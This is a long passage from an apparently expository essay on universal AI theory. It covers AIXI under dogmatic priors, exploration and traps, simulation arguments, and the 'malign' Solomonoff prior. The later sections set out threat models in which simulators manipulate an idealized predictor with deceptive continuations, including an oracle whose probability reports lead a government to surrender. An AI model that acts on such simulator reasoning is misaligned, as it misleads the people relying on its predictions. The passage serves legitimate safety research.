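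Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If *π* gets every third bit right, a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI's average reward at 1/3, which is worse than random guessing. However, an agent that expects very little reward from *π* has little to lose and may deviate from it. An agent that looks only one step ahead learns to predict the sequence, because threats about the distant future do not affect its choices.

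### Untested but testable

The threat is untested but not untestable in the sense defined earlier, because a single pull of the right lever would produce evidence. Any reward above zero would refute the threat, and a long run of zeros would support it. The likelihood ratio between the threat and the ordinary mixture is 1 only for the observations that *π* produces, but the agent never makes any others.

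AIXI takes the value of this test into account. With *v* = 0.2, pulling the right lever has a 9% chance of gaining at most 0.8 and a 91% chance of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of at least 0.11. The information is useful only if the threat is false, because otherwise no reward is left to collect.

The convergence theorems from the previous section don't help here either. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not, in general, the value of those it doesn't take. So the agent at the levers can forecast its next thousand rewards perfectly and still be wrong about the right lever.

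The agent's credence is stuck in both cases, but a designer can do more about an untested hypothesis than about an untestable one, because some action would test it. The designer could force one pull of the right lever, or show the agent the records of another agent that pulled it. Records help only if, under the agent's prior, the other agent's experience is evidence about what would happen to this one, and they can't rule out a threat that applies to this agent alone. Forcing the pull would test the threat directly, but if the threat is true, the test destroys everything the designer wanted to protect.

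Every value in the theorem lies between 0 and 1, so the result does not depend on enormous stakes, as Pascal's mugging does. The threat determines what the agent does because the agent initially assigns it a high probability and never lowers that probability. Capping utility, a standard answer to Pascal's mugging, therefore does not remove the problem.

The more an agent could gain by ignoring a threat, the more probable the threat must be to deter it. If obeying is worth *v* and deviating would be worth *v* + *d* were the threat false, the agent breaks even when its credence in the threat is *d*/(*v* + *d*). Keeping the agent at 0.2 when it could have 1 takes a probability above 80%. Keeping it at 0.50 when it could have 0.51 takes only about 2%, so a fairly improbable threat can block a small improvement.

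### What happens to measured intelligence

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence scores an agent by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. By this definition AIXI has the highest possible score, if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike and Hutter draw several corollaries for the case where they do not:

- For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI do almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. If the policy is a terrible one, AIXI's score on the original measure comes arbitrarily close to the minimum.
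- One can also leave AIXI alone and change the measure. Give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to maximum reward for ever. AIXI then scores close to 0 and its rivals close to 1.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores within *ε* of the maximum on some version of the measure.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Earlier work had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is. For any rival policy, some environment leads both to the point where they first act differently, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 and the rival 0 at every step from then on.

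They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The optimality described in *From AGI to ASI* still holds, but only relative to the agent's prior.

### Whether the prior has to be contrived

Such a prior is hard to rule out, even if nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter think the programming languages behind it should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist.

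Another idea is to accept only languages with short translators to and from a standard one. The dogmatic prior nearly passes this test. At *ε* = 0.1, a program from the standard language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe *π*, which takes few bits if *π* is a simple policy such as "do nothing". The test also requires someone to pick the standard language.

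A milder form of the problem affects every universal prior. Laurent Orseau proved that no agent of AIXI's kind learns to act optimally in all computable environments. At some point such an agent judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, and if the environment then changes, it does not find out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 at first, but may switch to 1 at some unknown date and then stays at 1. The agent starts with 50% credence that the switch never happens and spreads the rest over the possible dates, favouring early ones. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

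At the start, a plan that tries the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent will explore early on. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. Its credence in "never" rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455, so it never tries again. If the date was step 150, the agent misses half the available reward forever, even though a wrong guess would have lost it only one step's reward.

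### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace the trouble to a lack of exploration, and several methods add more of it.

- *Knowledge-seeking agents* choose actions for the information they expect to gain instead of the reward. The question about the right lever is wide open, so they have a reason to pull it.
- *BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore developed, normally maximizes reward but switches to a burst of knowledge-seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls over time.
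- *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random from the agent's posterior, acts as if it were the true one for a while, and then draws again. With *ε* = 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture, and many of those will have the agent try the right lever.
- *Optimism* means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data, so an unconfirmed threat has no deterrent effect.

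Such methods can make an agent *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in the long run its policy does as well as the best one available. BayesExp achieves this on average over time, whichever universal prior the agent starts with, if its planning horizon grows slowly enough. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved a similar result for Thompson sampling. He also showed that if recovering from mistakes takes less and less reward over time, the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the environment grows more slowly than time, given mild conditions on discounting. Exploration solves the problem if the right lever can do no lasting damage.

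Some actions do lasting damage. Leike gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, taking action *a* first leads to zero reward forever, and taking action *b* first leads to maximum reward forever. In the second, these outcomes are swapped. The agent has to choose before it can learn which environment it is in, so every policy does badly in at least one of them.

Asymptotic optimality does not count this loss, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. If the agent's actions no longer make any difference, every action is optimal. An agent can therefore meet the standard by entering a trap. The standard even requires it to investigate traps, since any of them might contain a reward.

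Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the true environment never offers near-maximum reward forever. Then, for any agent that is strictly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, every describable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The result for the averaged version of asymptotic optimality is slightly weaker. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

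The proof closely mirrors the one for the dogmatic prior, with a promise in place of the threat. Suppose an environment copies the true one until the agent has taken some course of action for the *n*th time, then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that has taken the action *n* − 1 times cannot rule this out. If it stopped there, it would fail badly in that environment and break its guarantee, which covers every computable environment. It therefore has to keep trying every course of action. If one of them has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, enough repetitions will almost certainly destroy it.

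One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Given their theorem, he and his colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

The dogmatic agent at the two levers reasons in the same way, but it has no experience, of its own or anyone else's, that bears on the right lever. The boy's fear came from having seen many things fall, and his prior connected those falls with his own.

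One can also exclude irreversible harm from the prior. Leike and Hutter note that their result fails for an agent that considers only environments where it can always return to where it was, provided that its planning horizon keeps growing. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is of this kind. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms which rely on this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, because they leave out the possibility of catastrophic failure.

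### Asking a mentor

An agent can also let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, and learns from what happens. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

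This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it depends on the mentor. A mentor who pulls the right lever will refute the threat, but one who, like Mentee, pulls only the left lever leaves Mentee's credence in the threat unchanged. Mentors may also avoid a dangerous course of action only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and so could not warn against it.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) obtain a stronger result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by also letting the agent transfer knowledge between similar states. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, both the reward the agent loses and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than time, even when some errors are irreversible. Transfer gives the agent a reason to expect similar dangers in similar states, just as the boy had a reason to think that one fall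 is like another. It cannot help with a threat that resembles nothing the agent or its mentor has met.

An agent with a broad enough prior can never rule out that some event it has not yet seen will bring the minimum reward from then on. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats the resulting wariness of new events as a safety feature and combines it with a mentor, to whom the agent defers for safety on only a constant number of steps. The agent is wary of new events whether or not they are harmful, so it can also avoid harmless ones.

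### Agents that belong to their own world

AIXI treats itself as standing outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that it assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Recent work has relaxed this and other assumptions of the original theory.

Some programs in the universal prior generate a history up to a point and then produce nothing more. In Leike and Hutter's definition of value, the missing probability contributes no reward, so a program that stops after a deviation is as effective a threat as one that gives zero reward forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows a wider class of utility functions and argues that reading the missing probability as total ignorance is as natural as reading it as a chance of death.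 A designer then has to decide how bad it is for a program to stop producing output, and no observation can settle that.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. The paper constructs a prior that covers universes containing other agents of the same kind, so that the agents' forecasts of one another converge to the truth. This solves a long-standing problem in the theory, but it does not remove dogmatic beliefs. The paper proves that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent's policy is its best response and no agent observes anything that contradicts its beliefs.

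Predicting oneself may even make the problem worse. The threat that deters AIXI requires a mechanism in the environment that punishes deviation. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can be deterred just by believing that agents who deviate tend to live in universes with low rewards. It would then treat deviating as evidence of low rewards, even if deviating caused no harm.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to such agents, but they note that its randomness could incapacitate the agent, as Cohen and colleagues had shown. They describe overcoming dogmatic beliefs while exploring safely as a critical open challenge.

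## Simulation hypotheses

The agent could have tested the threat in the previous section by pulling the right lever once, but no act would test whether its whole world is a perfect simulation. The brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is also untestable, but hardly anyone thinks it likely enough to act on. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that a related hypothesis might be quite probable.

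### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom assumes, as many philosophers of mind do, that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles that engineers already understand, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. It could therefore simulate the whole mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its power. Bostrom calls such a program an ancestor-simulation. A technologically mature civilization, which he calls "posthuman", could run a great many of them.

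Let *f*ₚ be the share of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ the share of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *n* the average number that an interested civilization runs. Each simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, so the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is

*f*ₛᵢₘ = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*n* / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*n* + 1)

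Suppose only 1% of civilizations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each of the interested civilizations runs a million. Then there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and *f*ₛᵢₘ is 100/101, or about 99%. Since *n* could be far larger than a million, *f*ₛᵢₘ can be small only if *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is extremely close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

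If a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, Bostrom says that your credence in being simulated should be *x*. Similarly, if a fraction *x* of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects, someone who has never had a DNA test should have credence *x* that they carry it. He calls this a "bland" principle of indifference because it applies only to the question of which observer you are. It is narrower than the principle behind Keynes's and Carnap's logics, which gave equal probability to any two hypotheses that look alike.

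Philosophers disagree about this step. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) distinguishes four readings of the principle and argues that two are false, one does not yield the conclusion, and one yields it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to believe. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) offers a different argument for the same conclusion, which he says avoids some of the objections to Bostrom's. Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, which puts the probability that we are simulated at about one in three. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a later figure from Bostrom of about 20%.

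As in the tram survey, evidence can change only part of the argument. It can change our estimates of *f*ₚ, *f*ᵢ and *n*, which are facts about the universe. Bostrom thinks that running ancestor-simulations ourselves would be strong evidence that such simulations are common, and so that we are in one, though Thomas denies that it would have to raise the odds that we are simulated. But someone who knew all three values would still have to decide how likely they were to be one of the simulated people. If the simulation is perfect, nothing they observe bears on that, and the indifference principle serves as the conditional prior.

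### Which simulations make predictions

Not all simulation hypotheses are untestable. They differ in what the simulators do:

- **Simulators who cut corners.** In 2012 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed that simulators with finite resources would have to divide space into a grid. The grid might be visible in the spectrum of high-energy cosmic rays, perhaps with current technology if the simulation is a crude one.
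- **Simulators who stop or intervene.** Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which a visitor from the future joins for one night. A guest who is still there the next day can reject the hypothesis that the world would end at dawn.
- **Simulators who hide their mistakes.** Bostrom points out that they could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. If they do this perfectly and never intervene otherwise, their simulation predicts exactly what an unsimulated world does.

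Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, notes that an anomaly in these tests could show that we are simulated, but no observation could show that we are not, because simulators could have programmed that observation too. The physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and in 2017 some news outlets reported this as proof that we are not in a simulation. Greene replies that simulators would need to reproduce only what we observe, not the systems that physicists infer from it.

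Finding no sign of a grid in cosmic rays would make a crude simulation less probable, but it would not change the odds between a perfect simulation and an unsimulated world.

### How 1% can decide

A high credence in being simulated need not change what an agent does. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a small simulation that will soon end. If it is, act *b* is better by 1 unit of utility. If it isn't, act *a* is better by a million units. The expected gain from choosing *a* is 1% of a million, or 10,000, and the expected gain from choosing *b* is 0.99, so the agent should choose *a*. It would have to be more than 99.9999% sure of the simulation for *b* to be the better choice.

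The result is the same if the agent thinks of itself as all its copies at once. If 99 simulated copies and one original all make the same choice, choosing *b* gains 1 unit in each of the 99 simulations, while choosing *a* gains a million units in the original's world.

However, the stakes and the number of copies are connected. If future civilizations have more computing power, more depends on what happens in the unsimulated world, but they can also run more simulations. Tomasik (2016) uses this connection in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* to argue against the view that effects on the far future always far outweigh effects on the present.

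Tomasik compares an act that helps beings alive now with one aimed at the far future. Let *E* be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and *N* the amount that a civilization's computers will later produce. Let *F* be the share of *N* that goes to simulating whole planets at our stage of history. Most such simulations would probably be short, since long ones cost more. The near-term act helps on the real Earth and on the simulated ones, so its value is proportional to *E* + *FN*. The far-future act matters only where there is a far future. Its value is proportional to *TDN*, where *T* allows for future experiences being more intense and easier to shape, and *D* for the difficulty of having a predictable influence so far ahead. If simulators choose planets in proportion to how many there are of each kind, then

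far-future value / near-term value = *TDN* / (*E* + *FN*) = *TD* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

If nobody runs simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio grows without limit as *N* grows. Simulations cap the ratio at *TD*/*F*. Tomasik tries *T* = 10,000, *D* = 1/1,000 and *F* = one in a million, which makes the far future ten million times as important. If *E*/*N* is 10⁻³⁰ and nobody runs simulations, the same *T* and *D* give a ratio of 10³¹.

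Nobody knows *F*. Tomasik says that the share of computing spent on such simulations could be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵. With his values for *T* and *D*, this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, because the ratio never falls below about 10. If *T* is 1 instead of 10,000, the two acts are equally good when *F* is about one in a thousand, and a larger *F* favors the near-term act. The decision is therefore prior-dominated only if we can reasonably expect future experiences to be about as intense, and as easy to shape, as present ones.

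A common reply is to act as though one is in the unsimulated world, where one's acts matter most. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions, because if he is right, his actions matter a lot. The remark fits the choice between *a* and *b*, where almost everything at stake is in the unsimulated world. It fits Tomasik's comparison less well, because the near-term act does good in every copy of the world, and there may be an astronomical number of copies. For the same reason, a 1% credence in large numbers of simulations is enough for his argument.

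### When the simulation outweighs reality

The agent that chose *a* valued the unsimulated case a million times more than the simulated one. Several things could change that.

Bostrom mentions that simulators might reward or punish people for how they behave, and says that an afterlife would then be a real possibility. If simulators give a reward worth *R* for *b* and nothing for *a*, an agent with 99% credence in being simulated does better to choose *b* once *R* exceeds about 10,100, which is roughly 1% of what is at stake in the unsimulated world. The reward could be much larger if the simulators live in a huge universe and give it there.

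But the agent also has to know what the simulators want. If 51% of them would reward *b* and 49% would punish it just as strongly, *R* has to exceed about 505,000. If they are evenly divided, the expected rewards and punishments cancel, and no value of *R* is large enough. As with Pascal's wager, whether they cancel depends on the prior, since nobody has observed a simulator. Bostrom suggests that simulators might judge people by moral criteria. Hanson adds that one would then have to work out what morality is common among people who are willing to play God.

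Selfish aims have a similar effect without any rewards. Suppose saving money for old age is worth 10 to someone if their world lasts and nothing if it ends soon, while spending it today is worth 1 either way. If they are 99% sure that the world will end soon, saving has an expected value of 0.1, so they should spend. The unsimulated world may contain billions of future people, but they don't affect this choice because the person cares only about their own life.

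Hanson concludes that people with ordinary human wants should live more for today and care less about distant strangers, whom the simulation may represent only roughly. He says they should also try to be entertaining, take part in pivotal events, and keep the famous people around them interested, in case one of them is a visitor who will otherwise end the simulation. He reasons by analogy with the simulations people make now, and admits that future ones will differ. His advice can also conflict with itself. Simulators might stop a simulation if too many people in it suspect they are simulated, but if many people in the real past had that suspicion, a simulation with too few of them would be inaccurate.

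Bostrom expects much smaller changes. He thinks ordinary science is still our best guide to how simulators have set up the world, and that being simulated would be no reason to "go crazy". This is sound advice for predicting tomorrow's weather, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about how long the world will last, because a simulation's past behavior is poor evidence of when its owners will switch it off.

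A limit on utility can also reverse the choice. If nothing in the unsimulated world can matter more than 50 times as much as the choice in the simulation, *a* has an expected gain of at most 0.5, while *b* still has an expected gain of 0.99. At 99% credence in the simulation, *b* has the higher expected gain whenever the stakes in the unsimulated world are less than 99 times those in the simulation.

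### Experiments that might end the world

Greene considers the more specific danger that simulators might end a simulation because of something its inhabitants do. If people in a simulation start running simulations of their own, the computing load on the original machine could grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate runaway programs.

Greene's main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. She values running it as the original Margaret at 1, running it as a simulated Margaret at −1, and not running it at 0. She could find out whether she is the original by running it, since only the original would survive to see the results.

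The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so they will probably decide as she does. If Margaret runs the program, the original probably did too, and there are millions of simulated Margarets. She is then almost certainly one of them, and the expected utility of running the program is close to −1. If she refrains, the original probably did too, and there are no simulations. Under *evidential decision theory*, which weights each outcome by its probability given the act, she should therefore not run the program.

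*Causal decision theory* considers only what an act would cause. It favors running the program if Margaret's present credence that this would end her is below 50%. But the probability that she is simulated, and so in danger, rises as she becomes more inclined to run the program and falls as she becomes less inclined. Some causal decision theorists conclude that there is no stable answer. Greene thinks that refraining is the rational choice, and that if Margaret expects to refrain for reasons the original would share, she should believe that she is not simulated. Her credence would then change because of what she expects to do, without any new observation of her surroundings.

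Greene thinks that much the same applies to humanity. His premise, which he considers deeply rooted in scientific practice, is that it is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it destroys us is exceedingly small. If the Large Hadron Collider had carried a 0.001% chance of destroying us, he says, only extreme benefits would have justified going ahead.

Greene also applies this reasoning to the proposed search for signs of a grid in cosmic rays. If we are in a research simulation about, for example, the causes of the First World War, discovering that we are simulated could ruin the data, and the researchers might end the simulation. Greene compares the search to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, because the player either dies or learns little from surviving.

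Simulators might instead be studying what people do when they find out they are simulated, or might be running the simulation for fun. Greene allows for both and says only that we can't rule out termination. It may also matter less if a simulation ends than if the unsimulated world does, but that doesn't settle the question, because the search has little effect either way in the unsimulated world. If termination is a million times as bad as the knowledge is good, the break-even chance of termination is one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could know whether the real chance is higher or lower. Greene is right that his argument, unlike Pascal's, uses only finite utilities, but the decision still depends on a very small probability.

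### Simulators inside the universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an idealized predictor could come to believe in simulators without being given a philosophical argument for them. The predictor uses the universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano called this prior "malign" because some of its shortest programs may contain agents who want to influence the predictor's user.

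*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the fullest exposition. The Solomonoff prior is the universal prior applied to prediction. Suppose the predictor has to forecast what someone will type next. A program could do this by simulating the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes far more computation, but the prior depends only on the program's length, and the universe probably started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and read off their results.

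The shortest program that produces a given output can be an indirect one. Xu imagines a version of the Python programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put normal Python in quotation marks and run it with a single long command. Likewise, if another universe has simpler laws than ours, the shortest description of our observations might describe that universe and a simulation of ours inside it.

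The inhabitants of such a universe could work out that their laws are simple and that the prior therefore gives weight to what they do. They could look for important decisions that depend on the prior, reproduce the observations leading up to one of them, and then add a false continuation that suits their aims. Until the false continuation begins, their program and the ordinary one make the same predictions, so no data from before then can change the odds between them.

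According to Xu, the program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, whose inhabitants later decide to deceive. It therefore needs no extra instruction to start deceiving at some point, which would have made the program longer and given it less weight.

Such a universe could have a very short description. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few rules and can form complex patterns. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading the output might take about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He estimates that the observations before an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. On these estimates, the universe itself need not take up much of the program. The whole program may still not be shorter than the ordinary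 one, because it must also pick out the right observations.

### Comparing the programs term by term

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the one with the simulators Adversaria. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both have the same physics. Each program then has three parts. The lengths here are invented to show how the comparison works:

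| | Ordinary program | Simulation program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | shared laws: 500 bits | shared laws: 500 bits |
| Starting conditions | Predictoria's: 300 bits | Adversaria's: 300 bits |
| Pointer to the observer | the predictor, among everything in Predictoria: 400 bits | the simulated predictor, among everything in Adversaria: 390 bits |
| Total | 1,200 bits | 1,190 bits |

The simulation program is 10 bits shorter than the ordinary-world program, so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give the ordinary world a probability of about 0.1%.

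The physics cancels out, and Dai sees no reason why Adversaria's starting conditions should be much more complicated than Predictoria's. That leaves the pointer, the part of each program that specifies where the observations come from. The universal prior does not assume that observations come from a computer or a living thing, so the ordinary program has to specify that they come from this machine rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only observers whose decisions they want to influence, so their program does not have to specify all of this information. They can also put the simulation's output in a place that is easy to describe.

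Dai adds that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations at once. That would not by itself make its program a trillion times more probable, because picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits. Running more simulations helps only if simulated predictors make up a larger share of what a pointer could pick out in Adversaria than real predictors do in Predictoria.

If the two universes have different physics, the simulation program also has to include Adversaria's laws. Wyeth reduces the question to whether those laws take more bits to describe than the pointer to our planet and predictor. He doesn't know which is longer, but he no longer thinks the argument contains an obvious mistake.

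Wyeth had been skeptical because he expected the universal prior to give sound conclusions, so if it assigned high probability to simulators, that would be worth taking seriously. He changed his mind because the prior treats the predictor as outside the world, like the "Cartesian dualist" AIXI. Under that assumption, it is unexpected that the predictor's observations come from a computer, and simulators would explain why they do. Wyeth compares this reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists." People don't need simulators to explain such observations because they know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it.

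In a review published with Xu's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior and can affect any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations, treats itself as outside the world, and can work out what kinds of civilizations arise in simple universes. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes the need for a pointer.

### An oracle asked for probabilities

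In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) shows that the argument does not need the universal prior. In his story, a government in a dispute with an alien civilization consults a superintelligent oracle that always makes its best prediction. The government asks how likely the president is to approve of the decision in ten years, first if they go to war and then if they give in.

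The oracle works out that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes little compute, and that there may be millions of simulations for every real case. It also works out that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. To influence real oracles, these simulators would show simulated oracles a president who approves after a surrender and is disappointed after a war.

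Suppose the oracle is 99% sure that it is in such a simulation, and expects approval at these rates:

| | In a simulation | In the unsimulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after war | 10% | 80% |
| Approval after giving in | 90% | 30% |

The oracle then reports a 10.7% chance of approval after war and an 89.4% chance after giving in, so the government gives in. This is the wrong choice in the unsimulated world. If the decision matters a million times more there, and the oracle weights each case by its stakes, war scores about 8,000 and giving in about 3,000.

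Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. One is that the oracle and the people have different reasons to think they are simulated. A farmer who is about to lose his home to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate him in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that he probably doesn't exist, since simulating it alone would be cheaper. (Bostrom was less worried about simulations of a single person. He calculated that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of them as of ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in one.)

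Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. Even if the oracle assumed that everyone else exists, a simulation of all humanity could still take few resources compared with those at stake in the future it might influence. He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations, he thinks it fairly likely that he is in a brief one that will end when he finishes, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But he would not bet $100 that the message will appear, because money would be useless to him if he won. He makes decisions almost as if he were in the unsimulated world. He has no good answer for people with selfish aims, and suspects that the ordinary idea of selfishness is incoherent.

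Simulators might also create large simulations or give rewards in their own universe. Matolcsi answers that deciding correctly in that larger universe would then matter even more, because unsimulated worlds are bigger in total than simulated ones. This argument holds for someone who values what happens everywhere, but not for someone who wants the reward.

Under the universal prior, weighting by stakes favors the unsimulated world only up to a point. If that world matters a million times more than the simulation, it outweighs a simulation program that is 10 bits shorter and so 1,024 times more probable. The two break even at about 20 bits. At 30 bits, the simulation program is about a billion times more probable, so the simulation outweighs the unsimulated world. Xu suggests that simulators could gain a 30-bit advantage by concentrating on a few targets. If they care about only one universe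 in a million and one decision in a thousand, they can put a billion times more effort into each decision they care about.

The agent must also know what it values before it can weight anything. A commenter on Xu's essay points out that an agent that learns its values by using the prior to interpret its experiences is open to the same attack. Simulators could then influence what the agent believes is at stake.

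### Limits on the simulators

No computer can compute the universal prior exactly, so simulators in a computable universe can't simulate a predictor that uses it and would have to guess what it would do. They might instead target a predictor that uses an approximation, but a practical approximation would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before it gives an answer is extremely slow. A complete simulation of the predictor would also have to include the simulators themselves, because one of the predictor's programs simulates their universe. That copy of the simulators would run more slowly than the originals and never catch up with them.

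Simulators may not need a complete simulation, just as a student can guess which questions an examiner will set without simulating the examiner's brain. Xu adds that the computation might be worthwhile if it gave simulators influence over many universes, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. He accepts, however, that a *speed prior*, which penalizes slow programs, might reduce the simulators' influence. A speed prior could also have drawbacks. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis too, leaving only programs that predict well without describing the world.

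For machines that people could build, the limits on computing seem more important than the comparison of program lengths. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, and Matolcsi doubts that the problem will matter in the near future. Kosoy disagrees, because an agent could reason about simulators in general terms without running any of their universes.

Data might also solve the problem. In another review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth points out that, with enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Simulators who make false predictions lose weight, so they can't keep their influence for long. But such guarantees limit only the total error, so simulators could predict correctly for years and save their one false prediction for a decision that nobody can undo, or for one where nobody learns whether the prediction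 was right. Wentworth also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that depend on the predictor's output, which includes any world where someone acts on the predictions.

Wyeth lists further conditions that Adversaria would have to meet:

- It must be simple and yet produce intelligent life, probably early in its history, since a late date could take many bits to specify.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have large amounts of computing power to spare.
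- They may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes whom they can't easily predict.

Predictoria must also be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. Xu answers such doubts by saying that the argument needs only one suitable universe, not a typical one. If half of all simple universes met each of, say, six independent conditions, one in 64 would meet them all, a penalty of only 6 bits. The list of conditions is a stronger objection if one of them is impossible to meet. For example, Wyeth suspects that caring about influencing every mathematically possible universe is a philosophical mistake.

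### Moments when nothing happens

Wyeth argues that the absence of interventions is evidence against the hypothesis that simulators intervene. Suppose they would intervene at any given important moment with a probability of 10%. Each such moment that passes without an intervention then multiplies the odds of this hypothesis against the ordinary one by 0.9. After 66 such moments, the simulation hypothesis has lost an initial advantage of 1,024 to 1.

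Dai counters that simulators could end each simulation after an intervention and start a new one from the predictor's untouched history. There would then always be many simulated predictors that have never seen an intervention but are about to see one.

Wyeth seems to be right about the long run. The weights of all possible dates for a first intervention must add up to a finite total, so the weight on dates still to come has to shrink toward zero, however often the simulators start again. But this can take a very long time, because the prior gives more weight to dates that are easy to describe, and important moments often are. Wyeth accepts that the possibility of an intervention could affect the predictor for many years, especially when it has an important decision to make. Simulators who never intervene lose no weight, but they can't influence the predictor by threatening to change what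 it sees.

### Rivals, and refusing to listen

Many groups of simulators with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that this is unlikely, because the penalty for length means the simplest universe could easily outweigh the rest, and because different groups would care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally powerful groups could share influence if each acted only 1% of the time. As a defense, he suggests letting very precise historical data determine the programming language that defines the prior. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history exactly to know which version of the prior to target.

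A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes that the agent refuse to do what simulators want. Simulators run simulations to change the agent's decisions, so if they can predict that it will ignore them, they have no reason to run any, and the agent is right to think that it is not in one. On this view, the problem comes from causal and evidential decision theory, and an agent that chose its policy with such predictions in mind would be safe.

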